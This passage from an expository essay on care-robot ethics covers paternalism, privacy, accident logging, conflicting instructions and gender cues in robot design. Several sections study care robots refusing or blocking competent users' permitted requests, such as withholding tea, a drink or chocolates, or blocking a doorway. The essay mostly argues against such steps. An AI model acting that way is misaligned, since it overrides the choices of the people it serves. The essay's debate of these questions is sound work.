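| Emotional appeal | It says that it will be sad if she refuses | The British principles forbid exploiting vulnerable users; EU law forbids manipulation that causes significant harm |
| Withholding help | It will not fetch her tea until she takes the tablet | Riek and Howard's comparison with a respectful human would exclude it; most texts do not mention it |
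| Alerting others | It tells her nurse | The European Parliament's charter requires explicit consent to collect personal information; the British principles defer to privacy law |
| Physical blocking | It stands in the doorway | Riek and Howard's respect for bodily integrity counts against it; the Chinese research guidelines require a way to stop the robot |

BS 8611, which asks for a risk assessment, sets no limit at any of these steps.

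The order is only approximate. The woman can still refuse the tablet after the robot alerts the nurse, while even the mildest reminder can become coercive if repeated. Draper and Sorell therefore prefer a persuasive robot to a persistent one, even though persistence has obvious advantages in rehabilitation.

They also set the standard that persuasion should respond to the person's own reasons. If a man avoids the park because he is afraid of tripping, offering him an arm addresses his fear. If he dislikes walking in the rain, offering to go with him doesn't address his reason and treats him like a stubborn child. A robot that answers every refusal with "let's do it together" would fail this standard, even if it sounded cheerful and gentle.

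Emotional appeals fail this standard more seriously, because the robot's supposed sadness tells the woman nothing about her tablet. Pressure is hard to call mild when it works without a relevant reason, as it did in the jelly bean experiment, even if it serves a goal she has stated.

A robot's refusal to help restricts people more when they have no other way to get what they want. When a robot refuses to bring a third whisky to a man with poor balance, he can still get it himself if he can walk to the cupboard, but if he can't leave his chair, the refusal stops him from drinking it. Some of the ACCOMPANY participants reasoned this way about Louis, who plays online poker through his robot. They would have accepted blocking the site because he could still gamble by other means. A designer who programs the same refusal into every robot will therefore coerce the most dependent users most.

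The participants' answers also depended on which human role they imagined. A servant is expected to follow orders, for example, but it would be odd for a nurse to suggest a game of poker. Sorell and Draper place excessive drinking between refusing to exercise and asking to be thrown off a balcony. Under the argument for weak paternalism, the man's own instructions matter more than the role. If he once asked the robot to limit him to two glasses, it may remind him of that and ask whether he is sure he wants a third. If he is, the robot should pour it unless the drink would put him in immediate danger, for example because he has just taken a sedative. If it refuses, it should explain why and leave the bottle where it is.

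### The dispute over protective restraint

Sorell and Draper's case for autonomy starts from how people treat the middle-aged. A man of fifty who relies on his daughter for meals and laundry is still free to choose friends she dislikes, make his own mistakes and take the consequences. Old age, stiff joints and a poor memory for names do not by themselves remove the ability to decide. So others should allow an older person the same freedom, unless that person is cognitively impaired.

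They therefore argue that safety does not automatically take priority. Someone may prefer being bruised for a week to using a walking frame, and should be able to switch off the robot's prompts to use one. They accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they want the threshold for intervening to stay high. Their robot would still refuse a user's request to be thrown off a balcony, since it normally could not tell whether the person was competent to make it. It might also report some falls against the user's wishes.

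In *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) begin with a carer's duty to keep people safe. That duty does not justify every means, because a straitjacket in a padded room would also keep someone safe. But they find it hard to deny that a robot should stop a child or an older person from walking into heavy traffic. They argue that a remote operator would be irresponsible not to use the robot for this, and ask why an autonomous robot should be different.

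They answer that nobody can yet trust the robot to recognise danger. A robot programmed to stop someone at the kerb might also take away a bottle of alcohol in case the person gets drunk and falls, a step towards what they call "authoritarian robotics". They point out that robots are poor at reading intentions, whereas a human carer can guess why a child is piling up blocks beneath a window. AI systems interpret scenes far better now than in 2012, so the objection is weaker when the danger is visible, like an approaching car, but still strong when the danger depends on what someone means to do.

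The traffic case is also a problem for the argument about weak paternalism. A pedestrian may never have stated the goal of not being run over, and seizing her arm is not mild. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that anyone may pull back a man about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The argument needs the same exception for people who have not noticed an immediate danger. The exception no longer applies once they know about the danger and have had a moment to think.

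If a competent man of 85 heads for the basement stairs to fetch a jar, knowing that they are steep, the robot may warn him, turn on the light and offer to call someone who could fetch it for him. It should not block his way, even if he has told it that he wants to avoid falls. Blocking him would violate the condition that any pressure be mild, and a robot that rolls in front of an unsteady man at the top of a staircase could easily make him fall.

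Carers might reasonably lock the basement door if a woman with advanced dementia has fallen there twice. Sharkey and Sharkey insist that such decisions go through the legal procedures that already govern restrictions on liberty. They warn that restraint by a robot could otherwise amount to imprisonment at home without trial. If named people have authorised the lock and must review it, locking the door is safer than having a robot decide whether to stop her each time she approaches.

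The two sides disagree less than their starting points suggest, partly because they have different people in mind. Sorell and Draper confine their framework to older people who can make their own decisions, while Sharkey and Sharkey include young children and people with dementia. Both also distrust the robot's judgement. When a robot cannot tell whether a choice is competent, the sensible default depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If someone asks to be dropped from a balcony, wrongly refusing does him far less harm than wrongly obeying. But a robot that wrongly confiscates his bottle every evening takes away much of his freedom to prevent a fall that might never have happened.

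### When competence comes and goes

Some users fall on different sides of Sorell and Draper's line at different times. A man with Lewy body dementia, in which alertness can vary from hour to hour, may discuss his medication sensibly in the morning and fail to recognise his own kitchen that evening. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires others to presume that an adult can decide, and to judge capacity for a particular decision at the time it has to be made. A single setting of "competent" or "not competent", chosen when the robot is installed, would not account for changes over time or differences between decisions.

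Sharkey and Sharkey show how much the right response can vary with the person's condition. In their example, an older woman opens a drawer full of sharp knives. The open drawer would look the same to a robot whatever her condition. A carer should not normally leap on her, but restraining her may be a duty if doctors have diagnosed severe suicidal tendencies. If she has mild dementia and manages well at home, even a warning may be inappropriate and irritating.

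The man with Lewy body dementia can state his goals in the morning to guide the robot in the evening. He might say that he wants to be talked out of going outside at night. If he then tries to go out at six, the robot has to judge whether he is confused or has changed his mind. He can never successfully refuse anything if the robot treats every departure from the morning's plan as confusion. But if it accepts every departure as a new decision, his instructions won't protect him when he is confused.

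The robot can avoid much of this difficulty by using mild measures in either case and leaving anything stronger to a person who can come and check. The engineer Roger Orpwood and colleagues built a smart home like this for a man with dementia. It turned off the cooker and taps if he left them on, but he could override it. When he approached the front door at night, the system played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. If he went out anyway, it alerted care staff in the building.

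That arrangement depends on having someone nearby. A man who lives alone, an hour from his nearest relative, could get lost in the cold before anyone reached him. The people setting up his robot have to decide in advance whether the front door will lock at night, and the best time to ask him is when he is thinking clearly.

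## Privacy against care, convenience and accountability

Before the smart home could encourage a man with dementia to go back to bed, it had to detect him at the front door at night. Most of a care robot's help depends on observing someone in this way. Designers therefore have to decide how much the robot may observe, who may see the data and how long to keep it.

### What a home robot senses

To cross a room, a robot has to track its position and detect obstacles. It usually builds a map of the home, then works out its position by matching new laser or camera readings against the map and counting the turns of its wheels. To recognise a person, it compares a face or voice with stored samples. The robot Pepper has 25 sensors, including four microphones and two colour cameras, according to Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*. Some robot vacuums, which are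 much simpler machines, also have cameras, microphones and remote video, and their apps keep floor maps and cleaning histories, according to Fradella, Grispos and Joun (2026), in *Your robotic vacuum is a witness*.

A robot can collect some of the most revealing information without taking pictures. A floor map and a month of movement data can show that only one of two bedrooms is in use, or when the house is usually empty. They can also show that a woman now gets up four times a night to use the toilet, which may be a sign of illness she has not mentioned to anyone. In *Is it always watching?* (2025), an interview study, one participant already found Google's inferences about her "a little bit creepy" and expected a social robot to infer more.

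Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the personal data that a function needs. To avoid a chair, a robot only needs to detect that something solid is there, which a range sensor can do without photographing the person in it. But a robot that greets its owner by name has to store her face or voice. *Beyond Tasks* (2026) points out that the sensing that lets a companion robot interact and adapt also increases the amount and sensitivity of the data it holds. The guideline is therefore easier to follow for a robot that only cleans floors than for a companion robot.

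### Control over data, or an appropriate flow

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a traditional view of privacy as control, in which privacy is complete when information about a person is entirely within that person's control and serves only their own ends. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different account, contextual integrity, which defines privacy as an appropriate flow of information, judged by the norms of the setting. Assessing a flow means specifying who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is, and on what terms it passes, such as in confidence. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) explains that, on this account, neither secrecy nor consent is enough to guarantee privacy.

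The two definitions sometimes give different answers. Suppose a user ticks a box that lets the manufacturer sell an insurance company records of how she walks. She has exercised control, but few people expect a household helper to report to insurers, so the flow is probably inappropriate. If she is unconscious and the robot gives paramedics a list of her medicines, she has no control over the disclosure, but paramedics normally receive this information.

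The tablet case is harder for Nissenbaum's account. A nurse is a normal recipient of news about a missed anticoagulant, which seems to favour telling her. But patients normally decide for themselves what to mention to a nurse, and a designer who looked only at the recipient would miss that an automatic report changes those terms.

Critics can also object that home robots are too new to have settled norms, and that some old norms are bad. For example, a family may take it for granted that a son reads his mother's letters. Nissenbaum's method handles such cases by asking whether a flow of information serves the purposes and values of the setting, but people can disagree about those too. User control at least gives designers something definite to build, such as a switch. Designers can sensibly combine the two approaches by setting the robot's defaults according to what is appropriate, then letting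 the user restrict them further.

Neither definition covers a robot that won't leave someone alone. Coggins (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots*, argues that people also need to withdraw from company, and that a robot can prevent this without learning anything about them. In one of his examples, graduate students working late at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hung a curtain between themselves and Kismet, a robot with an expressive face, because its gaze distracted them. This kind of privacy can conflict with data minimisation. To keep quiet at the right times, a robot has to sense whether its owner is reading, resting or talking to a guest. A button that silences it for an hour would avoid the extra sensing, but the owner would have to remember to press it.

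### Watching a patient day and night

Boden and colleagues give the example of a care robot that records around the clock. Suppose it looks after a man with heart failure who has already fallen twice. His doctors want to know quickly if he falls again or his heart gets worse, but he doesn't want strangers watching him in his pyjamas.

Sending continuous video to the hospital would satisfy the doctors but violate his privacy. Processing the data inside the robot can satisfy both guidelines. The robot can analyse the images itself, delete them and send only an alert if he falls. To follow his heart condition, the hospital may need little more than his weight each morning and a count of the nights when he slept sitting up.

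The robot may raise a false alert by mistaking a duvet on the floor for a person, so a nurse will want to check before sending an ambulance. The man could agree in advance that the robot will first ask whether he is all right, and will let a nurse look through its camera only if he doesn't answer. Falls are likely in the bathroom, where he least wants a camera. A range sensor that detects a shape at floor level would be more acceptable there, though it would probably raise more false alarms.

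The British commentary recommends keeping data for a limited time, but a gradual loss of walking speed shows up only over months. The robot can keep a weekly average of the patient's walking speed and delete the images used to calculate it. If the patient switches the robot off, the hospital should receive a notice that monitoring has stopped, because otherwise doctors may assume that the lack of alerts means the patient is well.

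*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) reports that some people feel safer with monitoring and accept the intrusion, while others reject it even when it could help them. It recommends cautious defaults and settings that users can see and reverse. Professionals also disagree. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), one therapist would have denied the robot any access to health information, and one caregiver warned against misusing such information to motivate residents. Data that the man shared to get help after a fall could easily be misused in this way to nag him about salt, so he should be able to give permission separately for each recipient and each purpose.

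If he understands all this and still refuses to be monitored, no technical option will satisfy both guidelines. A competent adult's freedom to refuse treatment is a good reason to put privacy first. His doctors could still offer him an alarm to wear round his neck that transmits only when he presses it.

### When outsiders saw inside

A robot's data can reach people its user never had in mind. In 2020 iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum, was training its software to recognise household objects, and contract workers in Venezuela labelled images from test versions of the robot. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that the workers posted at least 15 of the images in social media groups, including one of a child and one of a woman sitting on the toilet. The workers had access to the images because they needed to see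 them to do their job, so no hacking was involved.

iRobot replied that the pictures came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, and not from customers. About half a dozen testers gave the magazine copies of a general agreement of roughly 1,300 words. It allowed the company to use images for machine learning, but it didn't mention that other people would look at them. iRobot said that tests involving labelling had further terms of their own. One tester, who worked in banking IT, had understood that people would tag his videos and thought the company had disclosed this responsibly. He still objected that a contractor had been able to export the data. Better wording would have helped the other testers, but he needed better security.

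Outsiders can also gain access to a robot's camera by accident. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer his DJI vacuum with a game controller when he found that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, which gave him access to their live cameras. DJI fixed the fault with an automatic update on 8 February 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1389*. Processing images inside the robot gives only partial protection against such a fault, because an intruder who can switch on the camera sees whatever is in front of it.

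The owner of a NEO humanoid schedules when a remote operator takes over and can keep the robot out of particular rooms. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* adds that the system might be able to blur people in the operator's view, which would protect guests as well as the owner. The head of the company describes privacy as a sliding scale, with NEO working better the more data its owner gives up. That is probably true of the robot's performance, but the owner is also giving up data about other people.

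In Taiwan, a husband opened his family's robot vacuum app to talk to his wife, and the robot's camera showed her in an intimate encounter with a male visitor. Fradella and colleagues report that he recorded the encounter and used the recording to win about US$16,000 in damages from his wife and the visitor, and that a court then sentenced him to five months in jail for recording private activity without consent. The husband had legitimate access to the robot, so a stronger password would not have protected the visitor.

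### Consent against ease of use

Meaningful consent requires some of the interruptions that good interaction design removes. If a robot asked permission every time it turned on a camera, its owner would soon learn to say yes without listening. A robot that asked only on the first day would be pleasant to use, but its owner might later forget what she had agreed to or no longer be able to understand it. Riek and Howard's code asks designers to make informed consent as easy as possible, but consent given with a single tap may not be informed. A better compromise is to ask again when something important changes, such as who receives the data or which rooms the robot enters.

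Visitors make the consent problem worse. A lawyer quoted by MIT Technology Review objected that iRobot's agreement left one person to "unilaterally affirm the consent" of the whole household. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) also identifies monitoring bystanders without their consent as a risk. But a robot has to detect a guest before it can ask for consent, and it has to compare a face with those it has stored to tell that the face is unfamiliar. The least intrusive default is to make the comparison inside the robot, delete the result at once and store nothing that could identify the guest. The host can warn guests about the robot when they arrive.

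Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that even a clear explanation does not secure informed consent to a social robot. Their argument has four premises:

1. Informed consent requires a person to understand and absorb the relevant facts, and to make the decision freely.
2. Social robots work by prompting people to treat them as living beings, so some mismatch between how a robot appears and what it can do is unavoidable.
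3. Explanations cannot fully correct the resulting misunderstanding, because it comes partly from instinct.
4. The robot's social presence and apparent authority can also influence the decision itself.

They conclude that giving people accurate information is not enough.

The first premise sets a high standard, taken from medicine and research. A patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising she will lose a whole organ has received information but has not understood it. One could object that people buy cars and phones without meeting this standard. That objection is weak when applied to a machine that can watch someone undress, but reasonable for a robot that stores nothing.

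The second premise matters only if the misunderstanding affects the decision. A woman may feel that her robot is fond of her and still know that it sends recordings to a company. But if she thinks it has stopped recording because it has looked away, her mistake undermines her consent. Berzuk and colleagues accept this distinction when they suggest limiting mismatches to matters with little relevance to consent. A designer could put the robot's only camera behind its eyes, so that closing the eyelids covers the lens.

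To support the third premise, they cite evidence that infants follow a robot's gaze and that adults attribute agency even to a moving stick. This shows that the response is hard to suppress, but explanations can still have an effect. In van Straten and colleagues' experiments, children who learned that the robot lacked human capacities saw it as less humanlike.

In one experiment that supports the fourth premise, a robot urged people to continue a menial task. Although they knew they could stop at any time, almost half obeyed. Some said they carried on because they thought the robot could not respond to anything unexpected. Participants may also have wanted to please the researchers, so the result is only indirect evidence about consent at home. It is still a good reason to have a person ask for consent when the robot is out of the room, and to let users withdraw consent without telling the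 robot.

Informing users is necessary, but their signature does not justify everything a company does afterwards. Berzuk and colleagues compare robot makers to bars, which profit from weakening their customers' judgement and are legally required to look after them. They also discuss a Nao robot used with an autistic child. His parents may feel they have to accept the company's terms to get him help, and he may tell the robot secrets without realising that adults could hear them. His parents' signature does not make it right to play back what he said. The maker should choose settings that would be acceptable even if nobody in the family had read the contract.

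### The ethical black box

When a robot harms someone, investigators need to know what it sensed and why it acted. Riek and Howard's code requires makers to ensure that a robot's decision paths can be reconstructed. Data minimisation and deletion rules favour erasing the records needed to do this. If a family learns on Friday about an accident that happened on Monday, a robot that erases its records every night will already have destroyed the evidence.

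In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. The box logs the robot's sensor data, motor commands and decisions, ideally with the reasons for those decisions. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. By default, the box would record movements and short-range sensor readings about every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds or less often, and commands whenever someone gives them. Each entry would have a date and time, and a separate record would name the person responsible for the robot. When the memory is full, new entries would overwrite the oldest.

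A robot that records one image every ten seconds would store 8,640 a day, but the draft makes camera and microphone records optional. It also makes the record of decisions optional, so a manufacturer could comply without recording what investigators most need. The draft sets no rules on encryption or on who may read the data. Its checksum, a number calculated from each record, would reveal accidental damage but not deliberate tampering, because anyone who changed a record could calculate a new one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) had already identified the privacy of these data as a research question.

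*Robot Accident Investigation* describes a fictional accident that helps show which records are worth keeping. Rose, who is elderly, falls in her kitchen, and her robot fails to call for help. Investigators find from its log of the previous 24 hours that it had repeatedly lost its connection to her smart home hub and that its sensors were producing errors, almost certainly because a cleaner kept wiping the robot with disinfectant. They could have learned this without pictures or recorded conversations. But they also want to know whether Rose called out, and have to infer from her condition that she was too weak for the robot to hear her from more than two metres away. A record of sound levels might have helped them without preserving her words.

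Overwriting old data limits how long the log keeps it. Flight recorders keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and some car recorders only 30 seconds. A day of data is enough to investigate a fall that someone discovers the same afternoon, but not a medicine reminder that has been wrong for three weeks. Designers could keep images for a day and brief decision codes for several months. The robot could also save a protected copy when it detects an accident. Because it may miss one, as Rose's robot missed her fall, a relative or carer should also be able to save a copy by pressing a button.

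Storing the log inside the robot would keep it off servers like DJI's. It would not protect Rose from someone in her own home, and a thief or a fire could destroy it. Encryption could make the log readable only with two keys, one held by Rose or her representative and one by an independent investigator. The manufacturer could not then browse the recordings to fix and improve its robots, a use that Winfield and colleagues count among the box's benefits. A separate, less detailed fault log could serve that purpose.

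The seal also needs a rule about how investigators may use the evidence. In aviation, Winfield and colleagues explain, information collected in major accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. This encourages witnesses to speak openly. But Riek and Howard want a robot's decisions to be reconstructible partly for use in lawsuits, and an injured user may need the log to win compensation. Investigators could keep witness statements confidential but release the robot's technical records if a court orders it, because those records don't depend on anyone's willingness to speak.

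The woman who refused her tablet asked the robot to keep that secret, but a black box would create a new record of it. The draft standard has a field for spoken commands converted into text, so the log could include her request word for word. A two-key seal would prevent the nurse from reading it on her monthly visit, and a short time limit would normally ensure it was deleted. If the woman had a stroke that week, investigators might need to read it to find out why the robot had told nobody. She should know this before she decides what to say to the robot.

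## When the user's wishes meet other people's interests

The black box has two keys because other people besides Rose have an interest in her robot's records. Different people may pay for a robot, give it orders, work beside it or walk past its camera, and what one of them wants may harm another.

The user is the person the robot serves. The owner may be someone else, such as a daughter, a care home or a hospital. An insurer may pay for the robot, as Medicaid does for ElliQ in Washington State. Carers, whether employees or relatives, work with the robot. Bystanders, such as visitors, come near it without choosing to use it. Other members of the public may never meet it, but its design can affect how others treat them. One person can have several of these roles. A woman who buys a robot to help lift her husband is its owner and his carer, and she is also a user when she asks it the time.

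Most of the main guidelines refer to "users" or "humans" as though they all wanted the same thing. Riek and Howard's code protects "the human's right to privacy", but when a daughter wants to check on her mother through the robot's camera, a designer still has to decide which human that refers to. A few texts are more precise. Murphy and Woods require a robot to respond to people according to their roles, and the European Parliament's charter requires explicit consent from the person whose information a robot collects. Neither settles whose instruction the robot should follow when people in different roles disagree. Leineweber and colleagues list whose interests should come first as one question that the literature on elderly care has not resolved.

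### Competing instructions

In *Designing for Caregiving*, Stegner and Mutlu (2022) studied seven caregivers at a senior living community in the American Midwest, observing five at work and interviewing five. Four of the five interviewed wanted a robot to follow a hierarchy of authority. One thought that a nurse manager should program its priorities and that caregivers should be able to adjust them during a shift. Another expected residents to give it orders too. A third said that a robot should refuse some requests, and recalled a resident who had asked for somebody to kill her.

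The researchers recommend that a robot report to caregivers and check residents' requests with them first. If a resident with diabetes asks for candy, the robot would tell her that it has to ask a caregiver, who could also tell it how to handle such requests in future. Stegner and Mutlu say that residents' goals might conflict with those of staff, but they did not measure how far the two differed. They also interviewed only staff, and residents might have proposed a different rule.

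The study also shows that residents compete for caregivers' time. One caregiver who was helping a resident get ready for bed had to leave to assist two others. Caregivers put urgent needs such as using the toilet ahead of requests such as iced water, although one said that small things are "super important" to residents. A shared robot that ranked requests only by urgency might never bring the water. A robot that answered only calls would also miss the residents who, according to another caregiver, never press the call button and need someone to check on them.

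Suppose the woman with diabetes can make her own decisions about food, and that her daughter bought the robot. One evening the woman tells it to bring the chocolates from her sideboard for a game of cards with a neighbour. The daughter has told it never to bring sweets and to send her a daily list of what her mother eats. The nurse has told it to bring no food for twenty minutes, until she has measured the woman's blood sugar. The robot could follow one of four rules.

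| Rule | The chocolates | The list for the daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Owner first | The robot refuses to bring them | The robot sends it |
| Staff first | The nurse decides after the measurement | The nurse decides |
| Person affected first | The robot brings them at once | The robot sends it only if the woman agrees |
| Role by role | The robot passes on the nurse's request to wait, and brings them if the woman still wants them | The robot sends it only if the woman agrees |

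Putting the owner first is easy to program, because the robot only has to identify who bought it. The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, asked people how they felt about this in an online poll. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) reports that some people had already argued that a self-driving car should protect whoever bought it.

Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll with 325 responses. The poll described Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who cannot fetch things for herself and whose doctor has advised her to stop drinking. In a parallel case, a man who had had a stroke asked for junk food. More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should comply at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. Yet when asked directly whether ownership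 should matter, respondents split evenly.

People who answer a poll on a robotics website are not a representative sample. Some may also have changed their answers out of deference to medical judgement rather than ownership, since the other owner could have been a hospital. It could also have been an insurance company, and it is harder to see why buying a robot would qualify an insurer to decide what Emma drinks.

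An owner can reasonably limit what a robot does without gaining authority over the person it serves. A daughter who buys her mother a car may refuse to pay for trips to a casino, but she may not secretly use the car's tracker to follow her mother there. Likewise, the daughter who bought the robot could refuse to pay for a sweet-delivery service, but buying the robot gives her no right to the list. The maker should explain any such limits to the user before she comes to rely on the robot.

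Putting staff first works well in an emergency, and it gives the robot someone to ask when a resident is confused. In the chocolate case, though, it gives the nurse a power she would not otherwise have, since the woman would not need anyone's permission to open the sideboard if she could still walk to it.

Putting the person affected first avoids this, but several people may be affected. For example, when the robot brings the chocolates to a card table, its camera can see the neighbour, and the daughter will worry if her mother falls ill. The rule needs a test of who counts as affected, such as whose body, room or personal data is involved. The neighbour would then have a say about the camera, but the daughter's worry would not give her a say about the chocolates.

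The role-by-role rule assigns each matter to the person who should decide it. The nurse decides when to measure the woman's blood sugar, the woman decides what to eat, and the daughter decides whether to pay for repairs. This is the best of the four rules for a competent resident, because everyone gets a say and nobody can use a purchase or a job title to decide matters that belong to someone else. However, somebody has to assign these decisions before a dispute arises. The robot also has to recognise who is speaking, which may mean storing several people's voices.

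When a user can no longer make a particular decision, someone else may have to make it. The daughter of the widower with dementia wants his robot's emotional mode turned off, but buying the robot does not give her the right to decide that. A court or a power of attorney may give her authority over his welfare, but in England and Wales she would then have to act in his best interests.

### Gender and race in a robot's appearance

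A robot can also affect people who never give it an order, partly through how it looks and sounds. Riek and Howard's code rules out racist, sexist and ableist design. They note that critics have questioned the exaggerated femininity of some Japanese robots. They add that almost all humanlike robots have Asian or Caucasian features "for no discernible reason", while machine-like ones tend to be grey, boxy and masculine.

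People attribute race to robots. In *Robots and Racism* (2018), Christoph Bartneck and colleagues adapted a psychological test in which participants decide quickly whether to shoot figures on a screen. Participants showed similar biases against Black people and robots with a Black appearance. A care home that used dark robots to clean and pale ones to greet visitors might therefore reinforce a racial hierarchy without intending to. But robots could also reduce discrimination. Leineweber and colleagues report that a machine that behaves the same way towards everyone may avoid some of the biases of human carers.

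Experiments give designers some reason to use gender stereotypes. In a study described in *Gender and Robots* (2022), 84 men and 79 women preferred a healthcare robot that seemed female and a security robot that seemed male. *The effect of service robot occupational gender stereotypes on customers' willingness* reports that customers were more willing to use a robot whose gender matched the stereotype for its job. They expected such a robot to perform better and trusted it more, which fully accounted for their greater willingness.

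Other results are weaker or point the other way. *Trusting Robocop* describes one study in which a matching robot was more acceptable but no more trusted, and another in which participants rated a female robot as more competent than a male one at a stereotypically male task. In an online study of 89 people, *People's Perceptions of Gendered Robots* (2021), ratings of competence and trust depended on the task, not the robot's gender. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (2022), a review of research on humanoid robots, found that a robot's gender seldom had an effect by itself, though the effects it did find mostly followed stereotypes. For instance, people gave more money to female robots and smiled at them more.

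A robot can also break a stereotype through its behaviour. In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021) showed 311 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 15 videos of a female-looking robot. The robot encouraged two young people to study robotics, with particular encouragement for girls, and a male actor insulted it. Depending on the video, it then declined to respond, argued that teams of men and women build better robots, or insulted him back. Girls found the robot more credible when it argued or returned the insult, while boys' opinion of it did not change. The argument may also have reduced the boys' gender bias.

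Winkle, Jackson and colleagues, in *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, repeated the experiment with 66 adults in the United States, 82 in Sweden and 77 in Japan. Answering back made the robot more credible in all three countries, whatever the participants' gender or earlier biases. Both experiments used short videos, and neither included a male-looking robot for comparison. They are evidence that a robot need not be meek to be credible, but they do not show whether a care home resident would find a stereotype-breaking robot as comforting to live with as a meek one.

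A designer who wants a robot to challenge stereotypes may also face an awkward choice about the robot's gender. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes later research suggesting that male-looking robots may be more persuasive when they challenge stereotypes, probably because society gives men's voices more weight. Using a male robot could make the message more effective but also reinforce the inequality it criticises. Winkle and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people consider it more acceptable for a male robot than a female one to refuse a command. A robot that refuses to fetch a drink could therefore provoke more resentment if it has a woman's voice.

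### Comfort, choice and people who never chose the robot

The main argument against stereotyped design is that it can harm people who gain nothing from it. If an obedient, soft-voiced female robot leads people to expect obedience from women, it harms nurses and daughters who never chose it. The user's modest gain in comfort does not justify that harm, so designers should find another way to make the robot acceptable.

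The weakest part of this argument is the claim that stereotyped robots cause the harm. According to *Gender and Age Stereotypes in Robotics for Eldercare* (Weßel, Ellerich-Groppe and colleagues, 2022), evidence that these robots reinforce prejudice is scarce and inconclusive. The argument is stronger against a manufacturer's default than against a user's choice. One woman's choice of voice in her own flat is unlikely to change how anyone treats nurses, but a manufacturer that gives the same meek female voice to 50,000 robots could have a larger effect.

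User choice is also the best objection to the argument. An older woman may want a female voice in the bathroom for the same reason she would want a female carer there, and few people would call that prejudice. Someone else may hear a lower voice better. Denying either of them the voice they want in the hope of changing society would use their care for a purpose they have not agreed to.

But users often do not choose a robot's gender cues, because manufacturers usually settle many of them before selling it. Weiss, Zauchner and colleagues point out in *Navigating Gender Sensitivity in Robot Design* that subtle gender cues influence which tasks people give a robot. Asking users for their preferences still leaves other people out. Markelius (2024), in *An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations*, criticises design studies that stop at users' preferences and recommends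 also examining inequalities of gender, race, disability and class. In a care home, that would mean asking the women who work beside the robot as well as the residents.

Weßel and colleagues interviewed 16 professionals in the German-speaking area who develop, market, study or use care robots. Some thought a robot's gender didn't matter, or mattered less than whether the robot worked. Others wanted to explain to users how the robot works so that they would stop thinking of it as a person, or to remove all gender cues. One marketer had chosen a cute, childlike design to win people over. Still others wanted robots to be as varied as people and to suit each user.

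Each of these approaches has limits. A childlike robot may charm residents, but it can also suggest that older people are like children. Users often assign a gender to Pepper even though its makers meant it to be neutral. Letting users customise a robot could reproduce the stereotypes they already hold. Weßel and colleagues leave open how far a robot should make people uncomfortable to promote social change. Such pressure is ill suited to a frail person who depends on the robot for washing.

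There is some evidence that designers can reduce stereotyping without losing users' acceptance. Dufour and Ehrwein Nihan (2016) asked 121 people how suitable various robots were for light and heavy work on cars. When people were given information about a robot's technical characteristics, they judged it on those instead of on its gender. Jung, Müller and Boll, in *It's Not Warm But That's Okay*, explore how care robots that do not look human could convey warmth and competence through their behaviour.

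A sensible default design would have few gender or racial cues and let the user choose among several voices. But the user should not be able to choose how the robot treats other people. For example, no setting should allow the robot to laugh along when a resident makes a sexist remark to a care worker, because her job requires her to be there and she cannot simply walk away.

### Care workers and people who cannot afford a robot

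The caregivers whom Stegner and Mutlu interviewed wanted robots to take over chores so that they could spend more time with residents. Most did not want a robot to keep residents company in their place, and one objected that it "doesn't have a beating heart". The study cites a forecast that the United States will be short of 355,000 caregivers by 2040. Many robots may therefore do work for which there is nobody to hire. But the home's management decides whether to use the time saved for conversation or to cut night staff.

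Robots can also make care work harder. Leineweber and colleagues report concerns that carers will end up supervising and cleaning robots without paid time to learn how to use them, and that the robots will interrupt carers at the wrong moment. Routine tasks such as dressing someone also provide human contact, so handing them to a robot may save time but leave the resident with less contact.

A robot that protects a resident may also watch her carers. Jenkins and Draper (2015) discuss using care robots to check that carers follow professional guidelines. A daughter who suspects that someone is handling her mother roughly has a strong reason to want recordings, while a carer has good reason to object to being filmed for a whole shift. The robot could save images only when the resident calls for help, and the home could tell staff this in advance. That would not protect a resident who cannot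 call, so the home would also need unannounced visits by an outside inspector.

A robot's price limits who can benefit from it. The NEO humanoid went on sale at $20,000, or $499 a month. Public insurance can help with the cost. Leineweber and colleagues also report hopes that robots will reach places with too few carers, such as rural areas. But fair access requires more than supplying robots. If an insurer paid for a poor client's robot and cut their home visits, the client would lose human company that richer people could still pay for.

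Protecting users can also make robots more expensive. Processing video inside the robot requires a more powerful computer than sending it to a server, and a secure accident log adds to the cost. If only expensive models had these features, poorer users would get robots that exposed more of their lives to strangers. Regulators can prevent this by requiring basic privacy protection in every model, but the cheapest robots may then cost more than some people can afford.

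## Why a guideline often fails to settle a particular situation

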